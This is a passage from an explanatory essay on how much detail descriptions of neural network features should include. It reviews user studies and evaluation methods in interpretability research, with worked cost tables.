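Reading time hardly matters in this example, since even the long description takes only about five seconds to read. The long description does worse than the medium one because of the extra misses.

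How many errors people make also depends on where they use the description. In a railway company's log of cancelled trains, nearly every mention of bad weather would make the feature fire. The bare description would cause few false alarms there, so adding a qualifier would remove few.

None of the three descriptions is very good. "Bad weather that stops something going ahead" is only two words longer than the medium description and would avoid most of its errors. It's worth checking whether different words would fit the feature better before adding or cutting any.

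### Does more detail help people understand a system?

An experiment with a music recommender suggests that people can benefit from a lot of detail. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two qualities of an explanation. *Soundness* is how true each part of the explanation is, and *completeness* is how much of the system the explanation describes. A feature description is less sound if it names a trigger that isn't real, and less complete if it leaves out a real one.

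The recommender found artists through listeners with similar taste, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, received explanations on paper while they listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, they said why they thought the system had chosen it.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
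|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simpler tree | 10 | No |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A single property of the song | 15 | Yes |

Each participant's score was the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. People with the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and the two groups with less complete explanations did worst. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best.

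Sound explanations were hard to understand when they came with little other information. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 times for the others. But oversimplifying caused problems too, as the three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the low-soundness group. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness.

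Each group had only four or five people. The scoring may also have favoured the fullest explanations, because people who receive more information have more correct things to say. Participants did not have to predict what the system would recommend next, a task closer to predicting where a feature fires.

The participants also spent up to two hours on one system, which is more attention than people browsing hundreds of features will give each one. Not every kind of detail helped. Three of the groups could see how certain the system was about each song, but only two participants mentioned it.

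### How much better do longer descriptions fit?

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) measured how the fit of a description changes with its length. They described neurons with logical formulas that joined labelled concepts using AND, OR and NOT. They started from single concepts, repeatedly added another, and kept the ten formulas that best matched the neuron, as measured by intersection over union.

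For 512 neurons in a network that classified scenes, the average fit rose from 0.059 when descriptions used one concept to 0.099 when they used up to ten, then levelled off. For a second network, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, the fit was still improving beyond 30 concepts. Both networks are now old and small, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because a search that can use up to ten concepts can still return the best single one. Even with ten concepts, though, a formula and its neuron overlapped, on average, on only about a tenth of the image area that either one picked out.

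An earlier method had labelled one of the neurons "bullring". The fit rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The first two additions improved the fit by an average of 0.035 each, and the next seven by an average of 0.007. If each concept must improve the fit by at least 0.02 to justify the reader's effort, the formula should stop at three.

The ten-concept formula lists several kinds of pitch, court and baseball field, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas summarise it as sports fields except football fields. That phrase is much easier to remember, but a reader may also apply it to places the formula doesn't list.

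Sometimes a formula is long because the vocabulary lacks the right word. One neuron's best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The researchers recognised the neuron as a detector of vertical rails, a concept missing from their labels. Of the 88 neurons in their sample that responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, 28 had formulas like this one, whose parts had no obvious connection in meaning.

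Mu and Andreas measured how well the formulas matched the neurons, but not how well people understood the formulas. Later work on such formulas, including *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), still uses intersection over union, which doesn't measure the reader's effort or mistakes.

### Why do automatic scores disagree about detail?

An automatic score can favour broad or narrow descriptions depending on how the test works. Generation tests use a description to write texts, then score the share that make the feature fire. They tend to favour narrow descriptions, while detection tests tend to favour broad ones.

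The next table shows how the three descriptions of the weather feature score if the evaluator has the same expectations as the reader and is equally likely to write any of the texts it expects to make the feature fire. Half of the texts in the detection test make the feature fire, and the other half don't mention the weather.

| Description | Generation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 57% | 100% |
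| Medium | 82% | 95% |
| Long | 93% | 85% |

The two tests rank the descriptions in opposite orders. Generation doesn't measure how often the long description leads readers to miss floods, and detection with unrelated negatives doesn't measure the bare description's false alarms. Neither test ranks the medium description first, though it led to the least harm when both errors were equally harmful.

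The description "belt", which scored low on generation but high on existing text, shows part of this pattern.

However, Puri and colleagues found another feature whose description was so broad that it also scored low on existing text. A description that covers a fifth of the texts on which the feature is inactive will produce about 20 false alarms in a random sample of 100 such texts. So detection mainly favours broad descriptions when the texts they wrongly include are rare.

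Selecting descriptions by one score can also make them worse on another. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores from a set for Llama 3.1 8B. These were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

Han and colleagues, whose system SAGE revises descriptions after testing them, also used two scores. The first was the share of newly written texts that activated the feature to at least half the level of its strongest known examples. The second was the correlation between predicted and actual activations on existing texts. On average across the 12 layers they tested in three models, revision raised the first score from 0.30 to 0.59, but the second only from 0.64 to 0.71. A researcher who looked only at the second score might have decided that revision helped too little to be worth doing.

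Evaluators can miss what a description leaves out, whether they test it by writing new text or by predicting where the feature fires in existing text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose its description mentions only Socrates. Every text an evaluator writes from this description will make the feature fire. A random sample of existing text will probably contain neither trigger, so the evaluator can be right every time by predicting that the feature won't fire.

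Their alternative is to show the evaluator three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, comparing each correct description with one that swapped the medium and high activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, but for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring. Yes-or-no scoring could hardly distinguish the two descriptions, because the feature fires on the same texts under both.

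Zhang and Wang also found that longer descriptions may not help with the most active features. The evaluator put all three texts in the right order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, but it remained when the researchers let the explainer model write longer descriptions. They suspect that many of the most active features respond to several unrelated things. If so, better autoencoders might help more than longer descriptions.

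### Telling people where a model fails

A short warning about a model's mistakes can be more useful than a full account of how it works. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested statements about how accurate a model was on particular kinds of input, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". They call these statements *behaviour descriptions*.

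The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI system's answers, and 25 saw the answers with behaviour descriptions. The answers were mock outputs, which let the researchers control the mistakes. Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one difficult group and one of five in another. The behaviour descriptions appeared only with items from the difficult groups.

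| Task | Overall accuracy with AI and behaviour descriptions |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Significantly higher than working alone, but lower than the AI's own accuracy |
| Satellite images | No significant difference |
| Birds | Significantly higher than working alone, and higher than the AI's own accuracy |

The comparison with working alone combines the effect of the warnings with the effect of seeing an AI's answers. Comparing the two groups that saw those answers isolates the effect of the warnings. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly in any of the tasks.

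The warnings had one clear benefit in the bird task. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on two similar woodpeckers than people who worked alone, because they trusted its mistakes. Those who also saw the warnings avoided this. In the satellite task, people were about 90% accurate on their own, so they had little to gain from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

The hotel reviews show that a warning can contain useful information that people don't use. Each review had only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. On the ten difficult reviews, people could have got seven right by always contradicting the AI, but only three by always agreeing with it. Yet the warnings made no significant difference to accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI. A few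 extra words, such as "the opposite answer is usually right", might have been worth adding.

The researchers recommend that behaviour descriptions be simple, tell people what to do, and cover only failures that are common or serious. The last recommendation fits the cost formula, because a warning about a rare and harmless mistake prevents little harm. But the researchers took these recommendations from earlier studies and didn't compare long warnings with short ones.

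The researchers in this experiment chose the difficult groups themselves, whereas *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) is about learned rules in ordinary language. A rule for when to rely on a model can also be too broad. "Don't trust it on woodpeckers" is easy to remember, but if the model errs on only some woodpeckers, the rule could lead people to reject correct answers about the others.

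### Stating what a description excludes

A description can prevent false alarms by naming cases that don't count, as a near-miss example does. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to "lock-related constructs" in computer code. These constructs stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Han and colleagues' system tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate. The revised description therefore excludes ordinary uses of "lock" and "unlock", as well as "Sherlock".

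An exclusion is worth including if readers would otherwise expect the feature to fire on the excluded case and that case comes up often enough to matter. Some readers might well expect the feature to fire on a door lock, but few would expect it to fire on "Sherlock", so the description could probably leave out "Sherlock".

The music experiment gives a reason to think that listing what a system ignores could help. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of their sheets listed everything it used. Evidently, people can read a complete list without treating it as complete. But no group received a list of what the recommender ignored, so Kulesza and colleagues didn't test whether that would have prevented the mistake.

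An exclusion can also cause a new mistake. Some readers may think "Names of days, but not months" includes years, because they assume the writer would otherwise have excluded them too.

Testing a description against possible counterexamples is a good way to find exclusions that matter. A program does most of the extra work, so the reader doesn't have to, but the resulting descriptions can be hard to read. One description in Han and colleagues' paper begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy", which seems to mean that the feature responds to pieces of words ending in "m", and responds more strongly when the "m" follows certain vowels.

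A language model can probably process such dense wording better than most people. Han and colleagues used only language models to score their descriptions, so we don't know whether the revisions would also help human readers. To test this, researchers could give people the original description, the revised one, or a plain-English version of the revised one, and ask them to predict how the feature responds to the same near misses.

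### A short line with detail on request

Another approach is to show a short description first and let readers open a longer one. This helps most when someone reads many descriptions but needs only a few. Suppose a reader goes through 1,000 descriptions to find the weather feature, then judges the same 100 texts as before, with each error wasting one minute. If all the descriptions are as long as the one for the weather feature, the total time in minutes is as follows.

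| What the reader sees | Reading the list | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare descriptions | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Medium descriptions | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| Long descriptions | 90 | 14 | 104 |
| Bare descriptions, then the medium one for the weather feature | 10 | 12 | 22 |

The last option is best if the bare description is enough to find the right feature and the reader opens the medium one. If the reader opens it with probability q, the expected total is 40 − 18q, which is better than showing everyone medium descriptions when q is above 1/6. This ignores the small effort of opening the description.

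Researchers have tested this approach on people, though not with feature descriptions. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared four explanations of the training data for a system that recommended property. Each was either a summary or a detailed account, shown either all at once or in steps. After reading one, participants reported how demanding it was and wrote a critique of the system.

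Detailed explanations shown in steps led to the best critiques, and participants found them about as demanding as the summaries. Detailed explanations shown all at once weren't consistently better than summaries. Participants preferred the summaries, which suggests that asking readers which description they like is a poor way to choose one.

The study had only 32 participants, about eight for each kind of explanation, and the project page gives no test statistics, so the claim that the study resolved the trade-off is too strong. Writing a good critique is also quite different from predicting whether a feature will fire.

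Readers may not open the detail even when they need it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns people about manipulative tactics in chatbots' replies. The interface puts a broad label on a message and shows the specific tactic and an explanation on request. In tests during its design, people engaged less when the information took more effort to reach. The designers kept one mandatory explanation and made the later ones optional.

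In the music experiment, participants also rarely consulted the overview of the whole process. Half of those who did described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues propose offering such overviews on request, but their results suggest that many people wouldn't open them. So it seems better to put an exclusion in the first line if missing it would do serious harm, and to leave rarer cases for the longer description.

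### Combining formats and removing unnecessary detail

A description could show structured text and prose side by side. In Boggust and colleagues' experiment, prose worked better for days of the week and the structured pattern worked better for "p.m.", so the combination might prevent both kinds of mistake. But nobody in that experiment saw both formats for the same feature, so it didn't test whether showing both works better than showing one. Readers would also need to know which to believe if the two conflicted.

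A description can also become shorter without becoming less accurate. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for *minimal* sets of concepts that are enough to produce a classifier's decision. A set is minimal if it stops being enough when any concept is removed. One decision can have several minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest.

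A similar test would work for the qualifiers in a feature description. To check "often in news reports", a researcher could run the model on texts about cancelled journeys from diaries, novels and emails. If the feature fires on these as often as on news reports, the phrase doesn't help locate the boundary, and the explainer model should leave it out. Some qualifiers will fail this test only because the researcher tried too few kinds of text, so it's safest to test a qualifier on the texts it seems to exclude.
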